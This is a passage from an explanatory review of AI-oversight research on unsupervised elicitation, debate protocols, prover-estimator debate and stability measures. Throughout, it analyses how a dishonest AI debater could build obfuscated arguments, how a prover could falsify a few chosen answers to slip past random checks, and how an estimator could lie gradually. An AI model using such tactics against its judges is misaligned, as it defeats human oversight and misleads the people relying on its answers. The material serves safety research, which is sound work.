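where I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked correct, and α sets how much predictability matters. The search starts from a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time and repairs contradictions as it goes. The model then trains on the result.

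| Task | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels | Accuracy after training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |

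The blog task comes closest to showing knowledge without an argument. People got about 60% right, where guessing would get 50%, and the model got almost 80% without anyone having to follow its reasons. The method failed on a task Wen and colleagues built, in which the poem labeled better was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to pick the better poem, and it did no better than chance because what it had learned about good poems didn't favor those that mention the sun.

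More worryingly, the method might find a coherent concept other than truth. A model can also consistently apply the concept "what most people would believe", and a model that labelled examples this way would be a human simulator.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several related methods, including one that uses less compute than Wen and colleagues' method and produces labels about as accurate. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Almost every method sorted political statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were true.

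Lopsided data also caused trouble in a task that involved telling safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. The best method learned from labelled answers to the easier task of comparing the sizes of numbers. It ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with a large model and 67% with a smaller one, compared with 50% for guessing. No other method exceeded 75% with either model. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

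Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures only because they had the right answers. People would most want to use such methods when they don't have the answers, and a failure might then go unnoticed until it did serious damage. The experiments also didn't include models that deliberately resist revealing what they know.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators ranging from weak to strong and telling it how reliable each one is. Once the model is in use, people would ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Because no ideal evaluator takes part in the training, people would again have to trust the model to generalise as they intended. Learning the prior was meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

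## 2024: debates in which the whole argument is written out

A judge can avoid obfuscated arguments by refusing to take any step on trust. In 2020, Barnes told a reader that debate works if both sides write out their arguments in full, though this limits it to arguments short enough to write. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), presented at a machine learning conference in 2024, turned this idea into a theorem. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires, and that the amount of human judgement needed stays fixed however long the argument is.

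One example is an AI system that drafts laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but gained enormous power through a few key phrases in New York laws. The legislators who passed those laws didn't know how much power they were giving him. Paying lawyers to read every line of an AI's draft for each training example would cost far too much. In a debate, an opponent with the same legal skill would read the draft and show the judge the one phrase that matters.

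### One transcript and one disputed step

The debaters and the judge start with a program that outputs yes or no. The program can be a list of instructions in ordinary language. Alice claims that the output is yes, and Bob claims that it is no.

1. Alice writes out every step of the program's run, with its result.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks up that step and the earlier results it uses, and checks whether it follows. If it does, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

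When the true answer is yes, Alice runs the program once and writes down each step. Every step is correct, so she wins wherever Bob points. When the true answer is no, her transcript must contain at least one step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Bob runs the program himself and points to the first step where her transcript differs from his run.

For a program of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T. The log T factor comes from tracking the position in the transcript, which takes about 20 bits for a million steps. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Under these rules, it is a theorem that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues conjectured in 2018.

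Under these rules, a dishonest debater making the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 would have to write out the divisions behind each claim that "there is no prime factor in this interval", because the judge can't check such a claim directly. There are more than 10^308 numbers to try below the square root. The honest debater only has to write out a run of the primality test, which takes about 2,000 rounds of squaring a number and taking a remainder, and the short proof that the test works.

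If Bob can run the whole program, he can also win a recursive version of the debate, in which the debaters keep halving the disputed part of the run until one step is left. He always knows which half to choose, because he can run the program to the halfway point and compare his result with Alice's. The honest debater could not feasibly make such a check with the obfuscated arguments of 2020.

The theorem doesn't account for the work of coming up with a good idea. If the task is to find a plan, Alice presents a plan with a justification, and the program checks them. The proof assumes that the honest debater already has the plan, so debate can help a judge recognise a good plan but doesn't ensure that anyone will find one.

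### Human judgement as a black box

Some steps require an opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher tells the system to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, but nobody can write exact code for what counts as a clear flaw.

The theory therefore treats human judgement as an oracle, the computer science term for something that answers a question in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. The debaters predict what a person would say, while the judge asks real people, and only the judge's questions count as human effort. A review might contain 10,000 predicted opinions, but people need to judge only the one that Bob disputes. After training, Alice and Bob still debate, but no human judges are needed. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

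Older theorems show how a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful prover, but they need an exact mathematical description of every step and can fail when a black box supplies some of the answers. Debate still works in that case, because Bob can ask the black box the same question and compare its answer with Alice's.

People also disagree, so the oracle may answer yes only some of the time. Suppose Alice says 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a study. The debaters draw a random number together, so that neither can control it, and use it to record a yes with 75% probability. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate there and the judge asks many people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

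### When small differences of opinion add up

Alice could still cheat by making many predictions slightly wrong, each by too little for the judge to notice. The theorem therefore requires that the program's answer not depend too finely on any opinion. Let O be people's actual judgement and O′ any other pattern of judgement. A program M is K-Lipschitz if, for every input x,

$$\left|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| < K \cdot \max_z \left|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

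If no opinion z shifts by more than a certain amount, the chance of a yes at the end shifts by less than K times that amount.

Suppose a program puts 1,000 questions to people and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. If people answer yes to each question 99.9% of the time, the program outputs yes 36.8% of the time. If they always answer yes, it always outputs yes. A change of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a yes to each question therefore changes the program's chance of outputting yes by 63.2 points, so K must be at least 632. If the program instead outputs the majority answer, and 90% of people answer yes to each question, K is less than 3.

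The number of opinions the judge needs grows with the square of K, so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. For a program of about 1,000 steps, K must be well below 32. The program that needs 1,000 yeses is a conjunctive argument, and the method saves no effort on it. Written-out debate can handle conjunctive arguments when every step has a definite answer, because Bob can find the one false step, but it has trouble with them when the steps are matters of opinion. Later protocols also rely on conditions like this limit on K, called stability conditions.

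The fixed number of opinions can also be very large. When K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, because the judge has to detect an error of less than 0.2 percentage points. A tighter analysis might reduce this number. The theorem also guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning a single debate, although the majority result of 101 debates would be right about 98% of the time.

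A more basic limit is that the theorem treats people's judgement as the standard of correctness. If most people overlook a certain kind of flaw, an honest debater will correctly predict this, and the debate will return the answer their mistake leads to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conference slides list such biases, along with obfuscated arguments, as future work.

### Short for an AI, too long for a person

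A drawback of this protocol is that someone must be able to write out the full argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses T for the number of steps in that argument and t for the number an AI system may need to solve the same problem with steps that it can judge but people can't.

The longer version should always exist in principle. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, and under a standard assumption, translating one into steps of the other makes it only polynomially longer. But a polynomial such as n^100 gives 10^100 steps when n is 10. The post suggests that T might be as large as a language model's training set, while the model has learned shortcuts that take far fewer steps.

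Tacit knowledge often rests on a large amount of evidence. A doctor may judge at a glance how sick a child is, but a full justification of that judgment might have to include what the doctor learned from each of thousands of earlier patients. Even if a debater could recall all this evidence, there might be too much of it to write out. In that case, a debate that requires the whole argument in writing does not help the judge assess the answer.

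A recursive debate, if it worked, would avoid the need to write out the whole argument. Suppose Alice, an AI, makes an argument with 1,000 steps, and each step expands into 1,000 that a person can judge. The full version has a million steps. If Bob picks one step and Alice expands only that one, she writes 2,000 steps in total. With a third level, she writes 3,000 instead of a billion. But if her first 1,000 steps form an obfuscated argument, Bob has to expand all of them, so recursion no longer shortens the debate.

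The post proposes letting Bob test whether Alice knows what she claims. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he has chosen and gives the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims that an interval contains no factor when one of his primes is in it, Bob can prove it wrong by showing the primes.

A commenter objected that the copy could answer "I don't know" to Bob's number. According to the reply, that answer would indeed count against Alice only if Bob's problem were as hard as the original one, and the researchers didn't know how to state such an assumption usefully.

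Bob also can't always create a problem whose answer he knows. A hash function, for example, scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob is allowed to choose the output, he can scramble an input of his own and ask the copy to recover it. But if the rules fix the output in advance, he is no better than anyone else at finding an input that produces it.

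### Proofs that a machine can read in full

In formal mathematics, the whole argument can be written out and a machine can check every step, so no opponent has to choose which step to examine. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the largest recent case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of primes, with the company's Claude model. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, far more than anyone could read. Lean's core checking program is small and has versions in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. One version checked the Riemann proof in 28 minutes, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*.

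Proofs in ordinary prose remain easier to get wrong. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean code. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most results to be correct or fixable, but worried about errors in proofs that did not yet have Lean code.

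People using a proof checker must still decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even if it is about something else. Xataka reports that the statement used in the real Riemann proof fits on one line and was already in Lean's mathematical library, written by someone other than Alpöge. People therefore had to check one line instead of 17 million.

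The match can be harder to establish. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the proof's Lean code didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen still thought the code accurately represented a solution. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians were also discussing whether the proof answered the original question, although its logic was flawless.

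Most questions people would bring to a debate are harder to state formally. A formal definition of a fair contract, for example, might not cover the clause that makes a particular contract unfair.

### One prover and random checks

Chen, Kalai and Xi, in *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), also do without an opponent but keep human judgement as an oracle. They doubt that two AI systems will always be equally capable and properly motivated to oppose each other, or that one of them will be truthful. In their protocols, a single AI system, the prover, tries to convince a judge who can ask the oracle only a few questions.

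Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no such protocol works for every computation. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the judge has to check them all when there is no opponent to point out a false one. Chen and colleagues therefore give protocols for two special cases.

In the first, the computation is robust, so a small share of wrong answers from the oracle can't change its result. The simplest protocol has three steps:

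1. The prover lists every question that the computation asks and the answer to each, and sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the list so that it can't change the list later.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, run with these answers, produces the claimed result.
3. The judge picks entries at random and asks people whether the answers are right.

If a false result requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, 500 random checks will almost certainly expose it, however long the list is. The cryptography assumes that a cheating prover has limited computing power. Other versions drop that assumption but require more work from the judge.

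The second case needs an oracle whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of points, so a single random check will almost certainly expose a false one. People can convert a database into this form, but no one knows how to do the same for human judgement.

Chen and colleagues consider it natural to assume robustness for human judgement, since a result that changes with a few people's mistakes means little. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes, but not against a prover who chooses where to lie. In a conjunctive argument of 1,000 steps, a prover can change the result by falsifying one answer, or 0.1% of them. If five people judge each step, the prover has to falsify three answers out of 5,000, or 0.06%. Random checks would then be even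 less likely to find the lie, whereas an opponent who could check the whole list would find it immediately.

The single prover also has to carry out the whole computation and list every question it asks, so removing the opponent doesn't help when a version of the expertise that humans could check would be too long to write.

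## 2025: debates in which one side estimates how likely each step is to be wrong

The main advantage of recursive debate is that it can follow one path through an argument too long to write out. Debaters lose this advantage if they must write out the whole argument. In June 2025, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving) described a way to keep the single path. The opponent estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, instead of having to find the error, and the other debater has to show that one of these estimates is inaccurate.

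*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents the full theory. A July 2026 revision corrected a mistake in the first version's main theorem.

### How a round works

Suppose an AI system submits a large change to a program and claims that it works. Finding a bug by reading the code is hard. A reviewer can more easily guess which parts are likely to contain bugs and ask for tests of those parts. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent only has to do this easier job.

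The two debaters therefore have different roles. The prover answers a question and defends its answer, while the estimator supplies probabilities. At the start, the prover answers yes or no and the estimator says how likely "yes" is to be correct. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims. A rule that everyone accepts beforehand, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", determines how the subclaims settle the claim.
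2. The estimator says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. This also fixes a probability for each subclaim on its own.
3. A random draw picks one combination according to these probabilities, and the rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim. The draw tests whether the estimator's new probabilities agree with the one it gave earlier.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the current claim in the next round.

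In the last round, a person judges the current claim directly, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

Each time the prover says that a probability is too high or too low, it is making a bet. If the estimator gave a claim probability p, and the draw or the judge then gives the verdict z (1 for true, 0 for false), the prover receives

$$w \cdot a \cdot (z - p).$$

Here a is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and w is the round's weight, which grows as the debate goes on. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover can also earn a small opening reward. A yes or no is drawn at random using the estimator's first probability, and the prover gets the reward if the result matches its own answer.

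### One false subclaim among ten

In the simplest obfuscated argument, a dishonest prover defends a false conclusion that would follow if ten subclaims were all true. Nine are true, but neither debater can tell which one is false, just as neither could tell which interval contains a factor of RSA-2048. In a recursive debate, the opponent would have to pick one subclaim to attack, with a one-in-ten chance of picking the false one.

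The estimator knows only that the conclusion is false, so it gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be false. Every draw then contains one false subclaim, which makes the conclusion false. This matches the estimator's 0%, so the prover gains nothing by betting on the opening probability.

Each subclaim now has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, before weighting:

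$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.9) + 0.1 \times (0 - 0.9) = 0.$$

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying "too high". With q subclaims, the estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 1/q. If the prover hides the error in the same way in the next round, each new subclaim has only a 1/q² chance of being false. Nobody finds the error, and the debate usually ends at a correct leaf, but the prover has gained almost nothing by lying.

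The estimator needs accurate probabilities for combinations of subclaims as well as for each subclaim. If it treated the ten subclaims as independent, with a 90% chance each, all ten would be true in about 35% of the draws. That would contradict its opening estimate of 0%, and a prover who had called 0% too low would benefit.

### Stable arguments

A dishonest estimator could give the same answer when all ten subclaims are true. An honest prover would know that the chosen subclaim is true and would win the bet, but would gain only 0.1. The estimator would be completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each subclaim.

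To prevent this, the honest prover needs a stable argument. Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most δ. The step from the subclaims to the conclusion is ρ-stable if the probability this implies for the conclusion is then off by at most ρδ, however the errors coincide:

$$\left|\Pr[\text{conclusion}] - \text{truth}\right| \;\le\; \rho \cdot \max_i \left|\Pr[\text{subclaim } i] - \text{truth}_i\right|.$$

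In this formula, the truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A small ρ means the estimator can't deny the conclusion without being clearly wrong about at least one subclaim.

A conclusion that rests on a two-thirds majority has a ρ of 4. Suppose that a claim is true if most of 60 papers support it, and that 40 do. The claim fails only if at least ten of those 40 are wrong. If the estimator gives each of the 40 a 10% chance of being wrong, it expects four to be wrong, so the claim's chance of failing is at most 4/10, or 40%. The estimator reaches that limit if it sorts the 40 papers into four groups of ten and gives each group a 10% chance of being the only one that is wrong. An error of ten percentage points on each paper then produces an error of 40 points on the conclusion.

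Li and colleagues describe a contrasting case in which only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, so one wrong paper reverses the result and ρ is 50. A conjunctive argument with q true subclaims has a ρ of q. Scientists do a related check when they repeat a meta-analysis, leaving out one study at a time, to see whether the overall result changes.

### The mistake in the first version

The 2025 preprint by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras defined stability in terms of each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to the subclaims before it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that this definition caused an error in the main theorem. They fixed the error by using marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim on its own, and became co-authors of the revised paper.

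The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose again that each of 40 supporting papers has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, ten or more will be wrong only about 0.5% of the time. If all 40 rely on one dataset that has a 10% chance of being faulty, they will all be wrong 10% of the time.

The marginal probability of an error is 10% in both cases. But with the shared dataset, learning that one paper is wrong raises the probability that the next is wrong from 10% to 100%. A definition that allows only small changes in conditional probabilities excludes this case, so an argument could count as stable even though a dishonest estimator could overturn it by making the errors coincide. The corrected definition requires the bound to hold however the errors coincide.

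### Why later rounds are worth more

A dishonest estimator can still make its lie smaller with each round. Suppose the prover correctly answers yes, the estimator gives "yes" a 20% chance of being correct, and every step of the prover's argument has a ρ of 4. The opening probability is off by 0.8. To stay consistent with it, the estimator must be off by at least 0.8/4, or 0.2, on some subclaim. The prover picks that subclaim, and if the estimator lies consistently again, it must be off by at least 0.05 on some subclaim in the next round.

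The weights grow by a factor of ρ each round to offset this shrinkage. With ρ = 4 and two splits before the judge decides, they could be 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

| When the estimator's lie comes out | Error at that point | Weight | Prover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives true probabilities after the first split | 0.80 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| It gives true probabilities after the second split | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
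| It never does, and the judge decides | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The estimator can also stop lying gradually, but this doesn't help it. Let e be its error on the current claim, e′ its largest error on a subclaim, and w the current weight. Stability guarantees the prover at least w(e − ρe′) on average in this round. The error e′ that remains will have the weight ρw in the next round, so the total is at least

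$$w(e - \rho e') + \rho w e' = we.$$

The prover can therefore recover in later rounds whatever the estimator avoids losing now. If the weights stayed the same, the estimator could reduce its loss by prolonging the lie.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares the prover's total reward R with the opening reward v. Completeness means that an honest prover with a correct answer and a suitable argument can secure an average of about v against any estimator, however much computing power the estimator has:

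$$\mathbb{E}[R] \gtrsim v.$$

Soundness means that for every prover strategy there is an estimator, with computing needs not too much greater than the prover's, that limits the prover's average reward over all questions to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \le v \cdot \Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}] + \eta.$$

The estimator can make η smaller by using more computation. A prover that answers 70% of the questions correctly can earn at most 0.7v + η on average, while one that is always correct can earn about v, so training that raises the prover's reward should also make it correct more often. Developers can compare its average reward with v to see whether training has worked, but they can learn little from a single debate.

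An honest prover needs an argument in which every step is stable and the prover can correctly answer every subclaim if asked. Soundness requires neither condition, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by offering an unstable argument or subclaims that nobody can settle.

The opening reward has to be small, since otherwise it could outweigh the rewards that follow. Each further level of the tree divides it by ρ. Suppose that every claim rests on six subclaims, at least four of which must be true, and exactly four are. This is another two-thirds majority, so ρ is again 4. With ten levels of splitting, the reward is divided by 4^10, or about a million, so the protocol needs on the order of a million debates to separate honest from dishonest play. The tree has 6^10 leaves, so an opponent that guesses where a single error lies would need about 60 million. In a conjunctive argument, ρ equals q,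 and the protocol needs no fewer debates than guessing does.

The estimator may have to do much more work. It has to assign probabilities to 2^q combinations of answers, and the bound on its size includes a factor of 2^{2q}, which is about 4,000 for six subclaims, a million for ten and 10^36 for 60. The theorem therefore assumes that q stays fixed as the tree gets deeper, so a prover citing 60 papers would have to arrange them in smaller groups. The paper leaves open whether a better method could reduce the estimator's work.

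The proof constructs the estimator by starting with equal probabilities for all combinations and correcting them repeatedly. Each correction takes a bet, based on what the prover itself can compute, that would beat the current probabilities on average, and adjusts the probabilities to remove that advantage. The process ends when no such bet is left. The number of adjustments is limited, but each requires knowing the right answers, so nobody can run the procedure. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find one in some other way.

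The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a trained prover might still be wrong on some of them. It assumes, too, that the prover settles on a strategy before the estimator adapts to it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. However, Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a small language model in both roles and found no truthful reasoning.

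### Both debaters must know the same things

The estimator in the ten-part example was safe because the prover didn't know where the error was either. If the prover did know, it could pick the false subclaim, say that 90% was too high, and win 0.9 before weighting. The prover would gain by exposing its own error, because the bets reward it for knowing more than the estimator.

When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving answered that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics and similar computing power. In practice, they would be copies of one model, or similar models, and the estimator could read the prover's reasoning or context. Irving expected the protocol to fail if the prover was much stronger or a very different model. He wrote that any result of this kind needs some such assumption.

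Copies of one model satisfy this condition better than two separately trained systems do, but they can still have different information. If a prover has spent an hour writing a program, its reasoning may show where it took a shortcut. An estimator that sees only the finished program would have to find the shortcut itself, so it matters whether the estimator can also see the prover's reasoning.

Another reader asked what would happen if human judges had a systematic bias, such as finding pleasant claims more probable than unpleasant ones. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so it could look for places where people's judgements contradict each other. The estimator would then lose whether it disagreed with the judges or copied their inconsistency. Irving agreed that such bias could break the method even if training worked perfectly, but he thought some protocols might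 withstand certain kinds of bias.

### True conclusions that lose

If every honest argument for a true conclusion is unstable, the protocol has to reject that conclusion, because the estimator can respond to those arguments just as it responds to obfuscated ones.

Suppose an expert's argument has 60 steps, all true and necessary, and the rules use weights that grow by a factor of 4. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and says exactly one step is false, but it doesn't know which. An honest prover wins only 1/60 on whichever step it picks. Even with four times the weight, this is 1/15 of what it would have gained by directly exposing the lie about the conclusion. Larger weights could make up the difference, but the opening reward would then have to be so small that the debate would save nothing over checking every step.

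The honest physics arguments from the 2020 trials were much like this, with more than 60 nodes in a complete tree. Barnes commented in 2025 that the stability requirement rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition is more gradual. For example, it allows an argument that needs both of its two subclaims, with a ρ of 2. But each additional necessary subclaim raises ρ, which increases the number of debates needed.

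The prover needs only one stable argument for the conclusion. A physicist might therefore do better to offer several separate reasons than one long derivation. But if the only argument a layperson can follow is long and depends on every step being right, the physicist's justified confidence doesn't help.

An expert can also fail the other condition, which is answering every subclaim correctly. For example, a physicist may know that a perpetual motion machine can't work without knowing which of the listed forces is wrong. Irving explained that the theorem needs this condition because a prover could otherwise create stability artificially. It could rewrite a problem in terms of polynomials, which would provide plenty of independent evidence that the prover might have no way to calculate.

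### Independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested that independent evidence could provide stability. Their preprint replaced each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence, using an idea John von Neumann applied in 1956 to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. If each of five pieces is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time.

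That proof used the earlier definition of stability, and the same technique doesn't make a conjunctive argument stable under the corrected definition. An argument with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10. If each step rests on a majority of five pieces of evidence, an estimator can overturn a step by claiming that three of the five are wrong together, which raises ρ to about 17 and so makes the argument less stable. Extra evidence lowers ρ when the conclusion rests on many pieces at once and would still hold if several were wrong, as with the 40 supporting papers.

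Even then, the judge has to know that such a majority would settle the question. If all 40 papers use the same faulty dataset, their agreement shows little. The judge can't detect this by evaluating the papers one at a time, because each looks as reliable as it would if the errors were independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a short forum note, calculates that if the errors of any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of 1%, no number of pieces is worth more than about 100 independent ones.

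The debaters could argue about whether the evidence is independent, but the judge would then have to decide that question too. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* leaves open how to establish independence in general. A judge might be able to establish it for papers with published data, but would find this much harder with several intuitions that one model formed from the same training.

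### Does this solve the problem of 2020?

Commenting on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the theory but thought it should not change people's views much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the title "Avoiding Obfuscation" a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. The July 2026 revision kept the title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

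Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving on a safety case for debate, asked Barnes why she wasn't more persuaded. She answered that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Barnes and Christiano had asked how to accept long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, so she had always seen the problem as one of completeness.

This is a fair objection, since the new protocol doesn't cover the honest arguments that were hard to distinguish from obfuscated ones. But its soundness result still adds something, because in 2020 nobody had shown how to reward debaters so that they wouldn't gain by lying when neither side could find the error. The theorem also gives a measurable property, stability, that separates the honest arguments the protocol can accept from those it can't.

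Barnes gave two reasons why the problem might nevertheless be rare in practice:

- Obfuscated arguments may be hard to build for most false claims. She thought it plausible that her own recipe from 2020 would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together.
- Most things that debaters know may have an honest argument that is short and stable enough to win. She found counterexamples easy to think of, such as translating a language without a dictionary, but they might be rare. The honest debaters in her own trials might also have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

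Either would be enough to make recursive debate useful, but neither had been tested. The physics trials aren't evidence for one over the other, because the debaters weren't trying to build stable arguments.

Barnes also hoped for a protocol that could recognise when an argument follows the debaters' understanding closely enough for them to find any flaw in it. The proof behind a primality test has this property, but a list of intervals said to contain no factors does not. Such a protocol could accept some large, unstable arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects.

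Irving agreed with her. He wanted more trials with people and more sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because he thought most experiments after 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes favoured well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted experimenters to test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether they do significantly better than a baseline, because showing a significant difference takes many debates and encourages shallow ones.

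Pfau thought finding out how often stable arguments exist was a priority. He proposed a debate about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, in which the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to explain why one approach is more natural or clearer for a textbook, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

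## 2026: how far a conclusion may depend on single steps

The 2025 protocol can accept only stable arguments. In 2026, Li and colleagues designed a simpler debate based on the same stability number, ρ, and proved that no other debate of this kind could do much better. Brown-Cohen, who helped design the 2025 protocol, wrote the paper with the three researchers who found the mistake in the protocol's first version.

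They recognised ρ as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists already studied. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces its definition to Tal (2013) and to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2016).

### How many errors would reverse the conclusion

Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and everyone agrees that a majority settles the matter. If the conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66 papers, because 16 errors would still leave a majority of 50. A group of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if changing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block, because changing her answers on them would leave only 49 in support.

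Fractional block sensitivity measures how many sensitive blocks can fit into an argument with limited overlap. Give each block B a weight w_B of zero or more. For each subclaim i, the weights of all the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight these limits allow:

$$\rho = \max \sum_B w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

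If every weight had to be 0 or 1, the total would be 3, because 66 papers contain three separate groups of 17 with 15 left over. Fractional weights let the groups overlap and raise the total to 66/17, or about 3.9.

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same solution value. Here the dual puts weights t_i on the subclaims instead of the blocks. Every sensitive block must have a total weight of at least 1, and the aim is to use as little weight as possible:

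$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } B.$$

If each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, the weights in any group of 17 add up to exactly 1, and the total is again 66/17. The dual also gives Bob a way to check Alice. He divides each weight by the total to get the probability of picking that paper, which is 1/66 for every paper. If the conclusion is false, he picks a paper that Alice is wrong about with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%.

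Bob would have to do much more checking to be certain, because he would need to confirm 50 papers. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) presents the two numbers as solutions to two versions of one minimization problem. With whole-number weights, the minimum total weight is the number of answers needed to prove the result, and with fractional weights it is ρ.

Now suppose that only 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion. An error about any one of them reverses it, so each is a sensitive block by itself. These blocks don't overlap, so each can have a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. If Alice is wrong about one of these papers, Bob has a 2% chance of picking it. Each of the n steps in a conjunctive argument is also a sensitive block by itself, so ρ equals n.

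One formula covers all these cases. If Alice says that s subclaims are true and the conclusion needs at least m true ones, then

$$\rho = \frac{s}{s - m + 1}.$$

| Argument | Subclaims Alice calls true | Number the conclusion needs | Errors that reverse it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear majority of 99 papers | 66 | 50 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Bare majority of 99 papers | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Conjunction of 60 steps | 60 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
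| 60 steps, of which any 45 are enough | 60 | 45 | 16 | 3.75 |

Subclaims don't have to count equally. Suppose the 66 papers all use one dataset, and the conclusion also requires that the dataset is sound. The dataset is then a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, while each paper still needs only 1/17. The total weight rises to about 4.9. Bob checks the dataset 20% of the time and each paper about 1% of the time, and he catches a decisive lie about the dataset or the papers at least 20% of the time. The single-prover protocol by Chen and colleagues checks all entries with equal probability, so it would check the dataset in only one of 67 tries on average.

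### A debate that Bob can win without finding the error

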